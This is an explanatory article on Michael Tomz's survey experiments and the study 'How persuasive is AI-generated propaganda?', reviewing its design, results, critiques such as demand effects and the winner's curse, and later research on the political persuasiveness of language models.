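# Michael Tomz on the persuasiveness of AI-generated propaganda

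## Michael Tomz and the use of survey experiments

Michael Tomz is a political scientist at Stanford University who studies international relations and public opinion, often by running experiments inside opinion surveys. He ran such an experiment in December 2021 with Josh Goldstein, Jason Chao, Shelby Grossman and Alex Stamos for their paper *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Americans read either real propaganda articles, which journalists or researchers had traced to likely Iranian or Russian state-aligned campaigns, or articles on the same topics written by GPT-3, an AI system from OpenAI that generates text. The GPT-3 articles were nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda. Tomz had been using the same basic design since at least 2004, on questions ranging from military threats to foreign meddling in elections.

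According to Stanford University, Tomz studied international relations at Georgetown University (1992) and politics at Oxford (1994) before earning a doctorate in political science at Harvard in 2001. His homepage lists him as William Bennett Munro Professor in Political Science, chair of the political science department, and senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research and King Center on Global Development. According to *Michael Tomz*, his profile page at Stanford's Institute for Research in the Social Sciences, he has also directed that institute since 2022 and the Center for American Democracy since 2019. Those two directorships may have ended, since his homepage mentions only an affiliation with the institute.

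His early work included Clarify (2003), a program he wrote with Gary King and Jason Wittenberg to help researchers interpret and present the output of statistical models. He also co-wrote Relogit, a program for analysing rare events. His 2007 book, *Reputation and International Cooperation*, is about government borrowing across three centuries. Since 2011 he has helped run Stanford's Laboratory for the Study of American Values, usually called the Survey Lab, which he founded with the political scientist Paul Sniderman.

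### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different material and then ask everyone the same questions. An ordinary poll might show that readers of a certain newspaper hold certain views, but it can't show whether the paper produced those views or attracted people who already held them. Random assignment solves this problem by making the groups alike on average in age, party, and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the material.

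Tomz's research on "audience costs" is a good example, because they can't be measured cleanly from the historical record. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for threatening another country and then backing down. The idea matters in international relations because it might explain why anyone believes a threat. If voters punish bluffing, leaders who answer to voters will be wary of it.

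*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) presents the logic as a simple game. Leader A challenges Leader B over something they both value, and B can concede or resist. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff of *war*, or back down, for a payoff of *d*, which represents the domestic reaction. When *d* is lower than *war*, A would rather fight than back down, so B should take the threat seriously. When *d* is higher, B can resist and expect A to back down. Scholars disagreed about whether *d* was negative. Some expected it to be. Others put it near zero because they thought citizens understand bluffing or care only how the crisis turned out, and still others thought the public might reward a leader for trying.

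The historical record of leaders who backed down would not settle how large audience costs are, because of selection bias. Leaders who expect a backlash avoid bluffing, so the recorded cases come disproportionately from situations in which the public would not mind much. A historian who averaged over those cases could find small audience costs even if the true ones were large.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by inventing the crises himself. In one experiment, conducted in 2004, a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. Tomz randomly varied the background (the attacker's strength, motives and type of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the economy) so that the result would not depend on any single detail. Half the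 respondents then read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president made a threat and did not carry it out. In both versions, the invader ended up in control of its neighbor.

Of the people who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33 percent of those who read that the president stayed out. The audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 22 points. So *d* was negative, at least for this president in this story.

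The subtraction matters because a third of respondents disapproved of the president even when he did nothing. Without the stay-out group, researchers would have attributed all 49 points of disapproval to the bluff. The propaganda experiment also needed a comparison group, because some people already believe what a propagandist wants them to believe.

Voters' attitudes lend credibility to a threat only if leaders anticipate them, so in 2006 Tomz and three Stanford students gave nearly the same story to 47 members of the British House of Commons. Asked how most British voters would react, 59 percent of the MPs who read about an empty threat predicted disapproval, compared with 15 percent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. This 44-point gap is much bigger than the one among American adults, but the two aren't directly comparable because the MPs were forecasting other people's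 opinions. With so few participants, the interval is also wide, from 19 to 66 points.

Tomz has since used the design on a much larger scale. He, Kirk Bansak and Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries about a hypothetical Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden. They randomly varied whether the country attacked was a NATO member. Voters in every country surveyed were far more willing to fight for a member, according to the abstract in Stanford University's list of his publications.

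An obvious concern with all of these studies is that people may respond differently to a questionnaire than to a real event. A respondent reads a few sentences about a president and answers minutes later, without hearing a speech in the president's defense or a reply from the other party. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the text caused the difference in answers, but the difference might not be the same size outside the survey, and it might not last.

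### Reactions to foreign interference

Tomz and Weeks used the method to study a subject closer to propaganda, how Americans react when a foreign power tries to sway their elections. *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, their 2019 op-ed for the Washington Post, described a survey of 2,948 adults from March and April 2018. Respondents read a story about the 2024 presidential election in which China, Pakistan or Turkey favored the candidate who won. The researchers randomly varied whether that candidate was the Democrat or the Republican.

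One group read that the country stayed out, and only 5 percent of that group disapproved of its behavior. The other groups read about increasingly serious interference:

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and threatened consequences if that candidate lost | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
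| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked into voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

Spreading lies drew only six points more disapproval than spreading the truth. People seem to have objected mostly to the foreign involvement itself.

These numbers are probably a little high for the public as a whole. The full article, *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), is based on all 3,510 people who took the survey. In its online appendix, Tomz and Weeks classify 2,985 of them as attentive for answering at least 80 percent of the closed-ended comprehension checks correctly, and report that effects tended to be larger in that group. The op-ed's sample is about the size of the attentive group.

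Reactions depended heavily on party. Among Democrats, disapproval rose 53 points when the foreign country endorsed the Republican but 26 points when it endorsed the Democrat. When the endorsement came with a threat, disapproval rose 71 and 38 points, respectively. Republicans, in turn, disapproved more when the foreign country backed the Democrat. Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when endorsements or threats helped the Republican, but barely moved when they helped the Democrat. Yet respondents rejected military retaliation even when their own party was the target. Tomz and Weeks concluded that interference can divide and weaken a country without provoking the demand for revenge that a conventional attack would.

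Tomz and Weeks returned to the subject in 2023 with *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*, which summarizes experiments where a presidential candidate asked another country for an endorsement, political ads or an investigation of the opponent. Even when the story left no doubt that the candidate had asked for help, 73 percent of Democratic voters and 76 percent of Republican voters preferred their own party's candidate.

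Those percentages are levels of support. The effect is the drop from the support the same candidate would have had if the story had not mentioned foreign help. Tomz and Weeks describe the group that defected, which consisted of moderates and members of the candidate's own party, as small but possibly large enough to swing an election. Requests to allies such as Canada lost a candidate less support than requests to China or Russia, and offering a favor in return increased the loss. Voters punished the candidate less when party leaders defended the candidate or when it was unclear what had happened, even though the stories also included a rebuttal from the other side. That last result gives some support to the worry about bare scenarios, since the effect shrank when the stories included some of the argument and uncertainty of real politics.

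### From revealed interference to covert text

All of these election studies measure how people react to interference once they know about it. In some versions of the 2018 survey, respondents read only that there was a 50, 75 or 95 percent chance that the culprit was, for example, China. But everyone outside the stay-out group knew that some foreign country had acted, so they could be angry about it or forgive it because it helped their side.

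Tomz and Weeks also asked respondents to guess whether the interference had worked. Of those who read about an active operation (money, hacking or a social media campaign), 79 percent thought it had given the favored candidate an advantage. This figure measures respondents' beliefs about influence, and would be the same even if the social media posts in the story had changed no one's mind.

An influence operation is an organized, often covert effort to shape opinion or politics among a target audience. Covert propaganda is persuasive material that hides who is behind it, such as an article on a "news" site that masks its links to a state. Any effect it has is on readers who don't know its source, so to measure that effect, researchers have to show people the text and see what they believe afterwards, rather than ask how they feel about foreign meddling. Goldstein and colleagues did this,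 and told respondents only at the end of the survey that the articles came from propaganda sources.

The other four authors had researched such campaigns before joining the project. Chao, Grossman and Stamos were at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Renée DiResta, its former technical research manager, describes it as a center for studying online "adversarial abuse," including influence operations and state-backed propaganda. Goldstein, the lead author, held fellowships at the observatory from 2020 to 2022. He now studies covert foreign influence operations and the malicious use of new technologies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to his staff page.

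They and many policymakers and technologists worried that propagandists would use large language models, such as GPT-3, to mass-produce articles at very little cost. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that writes new text in response to an input, called a prompt. A prompt can be a question or an instruction, or it can include sample articles for the model to imitate.

Cheap AI-written text is a threat only if it persuades people, and there was little evidence about whether it does. Earlier researchers had asked whether people find AI-written news articles credible and whether they notice when AI-written content is false. Others had sent AI-written letters to elected officials to see whether they replied. None of these studies quite measured persuasion, because a reader can find an article credible without changing their opinions, or distrust the source and still accept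 the claim.

A persuasion effect is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Almost any competent article might shift a few opinions on a subject that readers know little about, and propagandists already have human writers. The practical question is how AI-generated articles compare with those that states already circulate, and Goldstein and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared them.

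They also preregistered their experiment, filing their plan with the Open Science Framework, an online registry, before collecting the data. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the answers can unintentionally favor the version that gives the most striking result. With a preregistered plan, anyone can check whether the published analysis is the one the researchers planned.

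## How the experiment measured persuasion and what it found

### The articles

The experiment started with six real propaganda articles, each 151 to 308 words long. Goldstein and colleagues used full articles rather than tweets because language models tended to do worse as their text got longer, which made the test relatively hard for GPT-3.

For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point, but not the rest of the article, to establish what to write about. They also included three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style and structure to imitate.

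GPT-3's output varies each time it runs, so the researchers collected three articles per topic, 18 in all. They discarded articles shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to keep the AI articles close in length to the human ones. They applied no other filter, so the main result is an average across the model's articles, including the poor ones.

Tom Stafford, who reviewed the paper in his newsletter *Reasonable People* (2024), picked one of the drone articles at random and found it grammatical but clunky. Its headline said that 80 percent of US drone attacks target civilians. The text gave average death tolls of seven people a month and four people a week, which can't both be right.

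To measure persuasion, the researchers wrote a thesis statement for each topic, a plain one-sentence version of what they thought the propagandist wanted readers to believe. In slightly shortened form, the six statements were:

| Topic | Thesis statement |
|---|---|
| Drones | Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, not terrorists |
| Sanctions | US sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped Washington control European businesses and governments |
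| Syria: chemical weapons | The US faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base |
| Syria: medicine | Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria |
| Syria: oil | The US carried out attacks in Syria to take control of an oil-rich region |
| Border wall | Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall |

Several of these claims are false or debatable, but the researchers didn't choose them for being false. Agreement measures how many readers accept the propagandist's claim, not necessarily how many hold a false belief.

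### The survey

The survey company Lucid supplied the respondents in December 2021. Lucid uses quota sampling, recruiting people until the sample matches the adult population on geography and demographics. Everyone in the sample has chosen to take online surveys, so it isn't a random sample. The researchers turned away people who failed attention checks at the start and excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 respondents.

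Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements, chosen at random, without reading anything about them, and these answers served as the control. The respondent then read an article on each of the two remaining topics, one about Syria and one about something else, and rated those two statements. Some articles were original propaganda and others came from GPT-3.

Every participant gave control answers on some topics and read articles on others, so a person who read about drones might have been part of the control for the border wall. *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), simplifies this design by describing three separate groups of participants: one that read nothing, one that read human propaganda and one that read AI propaganda.

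This design produced twice as many control answers as answers from people who had read an article. The control questions came first, so the articles could not have influenced those answers. Nobody rated the same statement twice. Instead, the experiment compared answers to the same question from different people, some of whom had read an article and some of whom had not. This avoids two problems with before-and-after surveys, in which people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they can tell that the researchers are looking for a change.

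The researchers calculated agreement in two ways. Percent agreement is the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis statement. Scaled agreement is the average response on a five-point scale, where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "disagree" as 25, "neither" as 50, "agree" as 75 and "strongly agree" as 100. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "neither" raises scaled agreement but not percent agreement. The overall patterns were similar on both measures, and the paper mostly discusses percent agreement.

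When the researchers averaged the results, they gave each topic equal weight and each GPT-3 article equal weight. They also adjusted the margins of error to account for multiple answers from the same person.

### The results

Both kinds of article increased agreement a lot:

| What respondents read | Percent agreement | Rise over control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4 | n/a |
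| GPT-3 articles | 43.5 | 19.1 |
| Original propaganda | 47.4 | 23.0 |

The original propaganda raised the share of people who agreed with its claim by 23.0 percentage points, nearly doubling it. GPT-3's articles raised the share by 19.1 points, about 83 percent as much. In both cases, more than half of readers still did not agree with the claim.

The 18 GPT-3 articles varied in persuasiveness. On most topics, each one was about as persuasive as the original. But one of the three articles on Syrian oil and two of the three on the border wall did significantly worse on both measures, and these and a few other weak articles lowered the average. GPT-3 was unreliable more than generally unskilled, which is why human selection and better prompts could make its articles as persuasive as the originals.

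Goldstein and colleagues also split the sample by demographics, party and ideology, news consumption and time spent on social media, and found no large differences in how much the articles persuaded people. In the studies of election interference, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans reacted very differently depending on which candidate benefited. The choice of topics may be one reason. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that people may know little about foreign policy issues and not have made up their minds about them, and that AI propaganda might do less to change someone's preferred candidate in a two-party election. The similar effects across groups are therefore good evidence about obscure claims about Syria or sanctions, but much weaker evidence about topics on which people already have firm opinions.

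### What it means to agree

Stafford thought the study was rigorous but had doubts about what its result means. The researchers had preregistered their plan, recorded where they departed from it, and shared their articles, data and code. He was 90 percent sure he would get the same result if he repeated the experiment.

He worried first about how engaged the respondents were. They were clicking through screens of text, and it's hard to know whether they meant their answers seriously enough to bet money on the claim or change their vote because of it. There is some evidence that people hold political views less firmly than their survey answers suggest. John Bullock and colleagues, whose work Mummolo and Peterson (2018) cite in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found that small payments halved the gap between the parties' factual beliefs. Goldstein and colleagues offered no such payments,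 so some of their respondents may have agreed with statements they would not have bet even a small sum on.

Percent agreement can also make a small change of mind look large. If the whole 23-point rise, from 24 to 47 percent, came from people who moved one step, from "neither" to "agree," the average on the 0–100 scale would go up by less than 6 points. The actual shifts were probably more mixed, but the rise could have happened without anyone becoming a committed believer.

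As in Tomz's other survey experiments, the effect might not have lasted, and the researchers did not contact respondents again to find out. They also did not measure behavior, such as voting, sharing an article or joining a protest. Stafford pointed out that people fear propaganda because it might make someone abandon an old belief or support a war. He thinks the results are consistent with propaganda having that power but are not evidence that it does.

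### Demand effects

Stafford's other objection is that respondents may have been reacting to the setup. They read an article that claimed X and then answered a question about whether X was true. Someone with no stake in the matter might agree just because they had been told X. The control answers came without an article, so any agreement produced this way would count as persuasion. Researchers call this a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because of what they think the researchers want, not because their beliefs have changed.

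Political scientists Mummolo and Peterson tested how often respondents try to give researchers the results they want. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people, including one by Tomz and Weeks on whether Americans are less willing to use force against a democracy. They told some respondents, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. The effects were no larger among those respondents, although we would expect them to be if people like to help researchers.

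Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect in the democracy experiment by 14 points. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference. Mummolo and Peterson also calculated that, under worst-case assumptions, demand would inflate a typical effect by two or three points. They based this calculation on people who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment without help.

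More recent work mostly agrees. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, studied 2,252 people. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger, and some of them first read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual. The share who thought the study predicted large gifts rose from 14 to 57 percent, but the average gift rose only from 32 to 35 cents, which could be chance. Across all three experiments, the researchers ruled out demand effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the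 potential impact of demand effects is limited.

Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025) provide the main evidence on the other side in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combined 252 effects from 52 studies. The average demand effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations, but effects varied widely. They estimated that the effect in a new study could range from fairly large in the expected direction (0.89) to moderate in the opposite direction (−0.46).

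These figures can be converted into percentage points, the unit used in the propaganda experiment. When 24.4 percent of people agree with something, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure is √(0.244 × 0.756), or about 43 percentage points. An average demand effect would then be about 9 points, well short of the experiment's 23-point effect. A demand effect at the top of the range would be about 38 points and could explain the entire result. That seems unlikely for an online survey, since most of the studies in the meta-analysis took place in person with students, and demand effects were smaller online.

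The objection still deserves consideration. Woodley and colleagues warn that their participants may have had clear views about generosity, animal welfare and politics, and that people without clear views could be easier to sway. Goldstein describes much the same lack of clear views among the public on foreign policy. It's also easier to guess what a study is about after rating four claims and then reading an article that argues for a fifth.

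Researchers may also rarely find demand effects because respondents aren't paying enough attention to produce them. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes this explanation to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson found some support for it, because many of their respondents could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. But people who skip the article can't be persuaded by it, so if they stay in the sample, the measured effect will be smaller, not larger, than the effect on people who read it.

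It also isn't clear that the reader Stafford imagines is showing a demand effect. Someone who knows nothing about medical supplies in Syria, reads that there is a shortage, and tentatively accepts it may not be trying to please anyone. Stafford himself called this an entirely reasonable response. It is a weak kind of persuasion, but it is the reaction a propagandist running a fake news site hopes for. Experiments that reveal a study's hypothesis to participants don't test for this reaction, because they are designed to detect people who try to help the researcher. The study also did not measure whether the belief lasts, which is what matters for this reader.

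### Why the comparison is more reliable

All of these problems affect the claim that propaganda raised agreement by 19 or 23 points. They matter much less for the claim that GPT-3 nearly matched human propagandists, because readers of both kinds of article answered the same survey questions equally soon after reading and had the same reasons to be bored or agreeable.

Suppose that a demand effect added the same number of points to both results. The 3.9-point gap would not change, although GPT-3's share of the human effect would fall somewhat:

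| Assumed demand effect (points) | Real effect of original propaganda | Real effect of GPT-3 articles | GPT-3's share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 19.1 | about 83% |
| 3 | 20.0 | 16.1 | about 80% |
| 9 | 14.0 | 10.1 | about 72% |

Even if the experiment had a demand effect of the average size found in the meta-analysis, GPT-3's propaganda would still have been nearly three-quarters as persuasive as the original. The demand effect would have to be about 15 points to reduce that share to half.

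If a fifth of respondents ignored the article they saw, both effects would shrink by a fifth. GPT-3's effect would still be 83 percent of the human-written propaganda's, but the gap in percentage points would be smaller than among people who read carefully. Skimming could also favor the weaker writer, since someone who reads only the headline won't notice that the death tolls further down contradict each other. The difference might therefore have been larger with a more engaged audience, but many people skim news articles outside surveys too.

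The comparison will still hold for beliefs a month later if both effects fade at the same rate, but nobody checked whether they do.

### The choice of thesis statements

Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that the comparison depends on how they identified each original article's main point, which was sometimes difficult because an article made several points. They gave GPT-3 a sentence stating the main point and tested readers on the same point. If they misidentified it, GPT-3's article would have argued for the claim on the test while the original argued for something else, and the comparison would have overstated GPT-3's persuasiveness.

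They responded by comparing the articles on measures that don't depend on the thesis statement. They asked readers whether an article was trustworthy, whether its purpose was to report facts or to push a viewpoint, whether it was well written, and whether the author's first language was English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on all four. The researchers admit that the originals may have been easy to match, since only 38.7 percent of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4 percent thought they were well written.

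This is only a partial answer, because the ratings don't measure persuasion. More people agreed with the original propaganda's claims (47.4 percent) than trusted the articles, so some readers must have agreed with a claim without trusting the article that made it. The ratings show that GPT-3's text could blend in with real propaganda, but not that it was equally good at making the point the propagandist cared about most.

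The results give a better reason to think that the researchers didn't badly misread the articles. Reading the originals raised agreement with the thesis statements by 23 points, which would be strange if the originals had mostly been about something else. A milder problem is harder to rule out. An original that makes three different points in its 200 or so words may persuade readers of all three, but the experiment would measure agreement with only one, while GPT-3 had only one point to make. The 83 percent figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

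## What human–machine teaming added

GPT-3's weakest articles lowered its average, but a real propagandist would not have to publish them. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also measured how much better the model did with human help, which they call human–machine teaming. GPT-3 still wrote every article. People improved the prompt, selected among the results, or did both:

| Human help | Percent agreement | Compared with original propaganda (points) |
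|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | −3.9 |
| Discarded articles that missed the point | 45.6 | −1.8 |
| Improved the prompt | 46.4 | −1.0 |
| Improved the prompt and kept the best of three articles per topic | 52.7 | +5.3 |

### Discarding articles and improving the prompt

To simulate the simplest kind of human help, a person read all 18 GPT-3 articles and checked whether the title or text made the claim in the thesis statement. Two didn't, and excluding them raised average agreement from 43.5 to 45.6 percent.

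In their September 2024 policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues blame two of the 18 articles for GPT-3's 3.9-point shortfall, but removing them closed only about half of the gap. To make even that much difference, the two must have produced about 19 points less agreement than the other articles on the same topics. That is as large as GPT-3's average effect, so they persuaded almost nobody. Neither article made the claim that readers were asked about.

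The researchers also simulated a propagandist who had help from a fluent English speaker. They corrected typos and grammatical errors in the propaganda used in the prompt and stated the article's claim in their own words. The resulting articles averaged 46.4 percent without any selection. Part of that improvement may come from how the experiment measured persuasion, because GPT-3 now had the exact sentence that respondents would later rate, so its articles could match the survey question more closely.

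The paper says both versions were as persuasive as the original propaganda because the remaining gaps of 1.8 and 1.0 points were not statistically significant. Chance could produce gaps of that size between equally persuasive articles, but that doesn't show that these articles were equally persuasive. If about 340 people read each article (an assumption explained below), the margin of error on each gap is roughly 2.5 points. Even without the two bad articles, GPT-3 could have been anywhere from slightly more persuasive than the originals to about 4 points less, a range that includes the gap measured before those articles were removed. To show that two kinds of article are equally persuasive, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

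### The best of three

The 52.7 percent figure is the only one higher than the original propaganda's. To get it, the researchers used the improved prompt and then counted only the article on each topic that had persuaded the most respondents.

Tomz described this step differently to Stanford HAI, saying that people had curated the output by "discarding articles that failed to make the intended point." HAI's article says that this and the edited prompts brought agreement to nearly 53 percent. In the paper, that number comes from keeping the best-performing articles, and the policy brief also describes selecting the most persuasive of the three. The difference matters because anyone who reads English can spot an article that misses the point, but the researchers needed the survey results to know which articles were most persuasive.

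Stafford doesn't think the best-of-three result means anything, because dropping the articles that did worse has to raise the average of the rest. He also said that the paper's main claims don't depend on this comparison. That is true of the finding that GPT-3 nearly matched human propagandists. But the paper's conclusion and the policy brief also say that teaming can make AI articles *more* persuasive than the originals, and that claim does depend on it.

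Dropping weak articles is a good strategy if some really are weaker, but survey scores are partly luck. Suppose three articles are equally persuasive and would each score 46 percent with unlimited readers. With a few hundred readers each, they might score 44, 46 and 49 percent, and anyone who kept only the highest-scoring one would report 49. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study how it misleads people who run an experiment, adopt the highest-scoring option, and expect that option to keep doing as well.

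### How much of the gain is real

A rough calculation, not from the paper, can separate luck from real differences. It assumes 340 readers per article. The 8,221 respondents each read two articles, for about 16,400 readings. Dividing these evenly among the six originals and two sets of 18 GPT-3 articles would give about 390 readers per article. The calculation uses a lower number because the paper also mentions an edited set of propaganda, so the survey may have included other articles.

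With 340 readers and agreement around 46 percent, the standard error of one article's score is √(0.464 × 0.536 / 340), or about 2.7 percentage points. The highest of three random draws from a normal distribution averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*. So if the articles on a topic were all equally persuasive, picking the highest-scoring of three would raise the score by about 2.3 points (0.85 × 2.7) by chance.

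The gain was 6.3 points, from 46.4 to 52.7. Chance alone would rarely add more than about 3.5 points to an average over six topics, so some of the articles must have been better than others.

Assuming that real differences and sampling error both follow a normal distribution gives an estimate of how much of the gain was real. A gain of 6.3 points then implies that scores on the same topic had a standard deviation of about 7.4 points (6.3 / 0.85), and so a variance of about 55. Sampling error accounts for about 7 of that (2.7 squared). The remaining 87 percent reflects real differences, so about 5.5 points of the gain would be real. Berman and colleagues describe the same logic as shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the average, and noisier scores further.

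The result doesn't depend much on the number of readers:

| Readers per article | Gain from luck if articles were equally persuasive (points) | Real part of the 6.3-point gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 340 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 390 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

With 340 readers, the best GPT-3 articles would score about 51.9 percent after this correction, 4.5 points above the original propaganda. Real differences between articles might not follow a normal distribution, especially if a few articles were very bad and the rest were similar. But chance can't have raised the winning article's score more than it raised the score of the luckiest of the three, which gains only 2.3 points on average. So we should expect at least 4 points of the gain to be real, however the articles differ. The best GPT-3 articles would then still be 3 points ahead of the originals, which is about the margin of error.

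The same calculation makes the benefit of the improved prompt look less certain. It implies that articles from a single prompt really differed, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If someone ran GPT-3 again with the same prompts, the average of 18 new articles could easily be a point or two higher or lower. The improved prompt's 2.9-point advantage over the original could therefore be due to which articles GPT-3 happened to write.

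Anyone could check the best-of-three result with the study's public data, without a new survey. They would randomly split the respondents in half, use one half to pick the best article on each topic, and use only the other half to measure how persuasive those articles were. An article picked by luck in the first half would have no advantage in the second. The gain would be about 5 points if the estimate above is right, or around zero if the articles were all equally persuasive.

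Splitting the sample leaves only 170 readers per article in each half, so the analyst would pick the wrong article more often and have a larger margin of error. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results, which is called cross-fitting, recovers some of the lost precision. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's true value when the options were similar. When the options differed a lot, the uncorrected score did best, since luck probably hadn't decided the winner.

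### An uneven comparison

Even a perfect estimate would compare the best of three AI articles with human articles that weren't selected this way, because the experiment had only one original per topic. If human drafts vary as much as GPT-3's did, keeping the best of three would also raise the human score by about 5.5 points, to around 53 percent, and GPT-3's lead would disappear. But two extra drafts cost almost nothing from a model and triple the work for a human writer, which might matter more to a propagandist than who writes better.

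The propagandist would also have to find out which draft was best. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could choose for themselves or ask a crowd. Choosing by instinct probably wouldn't work well. People who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups did no better than members of the public at predicting which of 172 political messages would be most effective, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

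Experience with political advertising suggests the same. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Ads were commonly 50 percent more or less persuasive than average. Yet popular theories, such as that negative or emotional ads work better, explained very little of the variation, and features that seemed to help in 2018 didn't reliably help in 2020. The researchers concluded that there may be no alternative to testing the ads on people.

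The 52.7 percent figure therefore applies to a propagandist who has test readers. At an assumed 340 readers per article, identifying the six winners took about 6,000 readings. A propagandist who relied on their own judgment could remove the articles that missed the point, but should expect a result closer to 46 percent.

### People as editors and selectors

In all three forms of teaming, people acted as editors. They corrected the input, checked the output, and chose what to keep. Goldstein told The Debrief (*Study*, 2024) that a propagandist no longer needs to be fluent in the audience's language or hire many writers. The experiment mostly supports him, because GPT-3 reached 43.5 percent without a fluent speaker's help, and that help added only about 3 points. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, 2025) likewise reports that AI made communication across languages and media more efficient.

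Newer models should need even less editing. The Stanford HAI article about Tomz's work predicted that a model like GPT-4 would write more persuasive propaganda with less human intervention. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) supports the prediction about human intervention. The researchers had 24 models write 720 short political messages and tested them on 25,982 Americans. The two most advanced models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, wrote coherently and argued for the assigned position every time, so a person checking for messages that missed the point would have had none to discard.

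Selecting the most persuasive text may also matter less with better models, and people no longer have to do it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much a chatbot's reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers measured the results on new participants, which avoids the winner's curse.

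This selection made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, but added only 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models gave more consistent replies, which left less variation to choose from. The study tested conversations rather than articles, so its results aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's 5.5 points. The automated selector still depended on test readers, since it had learned what persuades people from more than 56,000 earlier conversations with them.

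## What the finding implies for influence operations

Goldstein and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate how persuasive AI propaganda can be relative to human propaganda. Language models have improved since GPT-3. Propagandists could also use them to show people many articles on a subject, while each respondent in the experiment read only one. AI would also save propagandists money, which they could spend on fake accounts and on "news" sites that hide their links to a state.

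Later evidence mostly supports the claims about better models and cheaper text. The idea that more text brings more influence has much less support, because propagandists still have to get people to read it.

The argument is also only about how AI compares with human writers, so the rise in agreement could be smaller than 19 points outside a survey, where people can scroll past the article.

### Newer models

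Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment with a current model, so the evidence comes from studies of other topics and formats. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-3 propaganda experiment. They found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Results varied a lot between studies, though, and the average is already dated, because five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

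More recent models did better against a human benchmark in Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, the researchers had Americans chat with one of four AI models or watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose 20.3 points after a chat and 13.5 points after the video. Even with the least persuasive model, Grok 4, it rose 18.8 points. Chatbots were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for a video. However, the video figure came from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had replaced the new video with a blank page.

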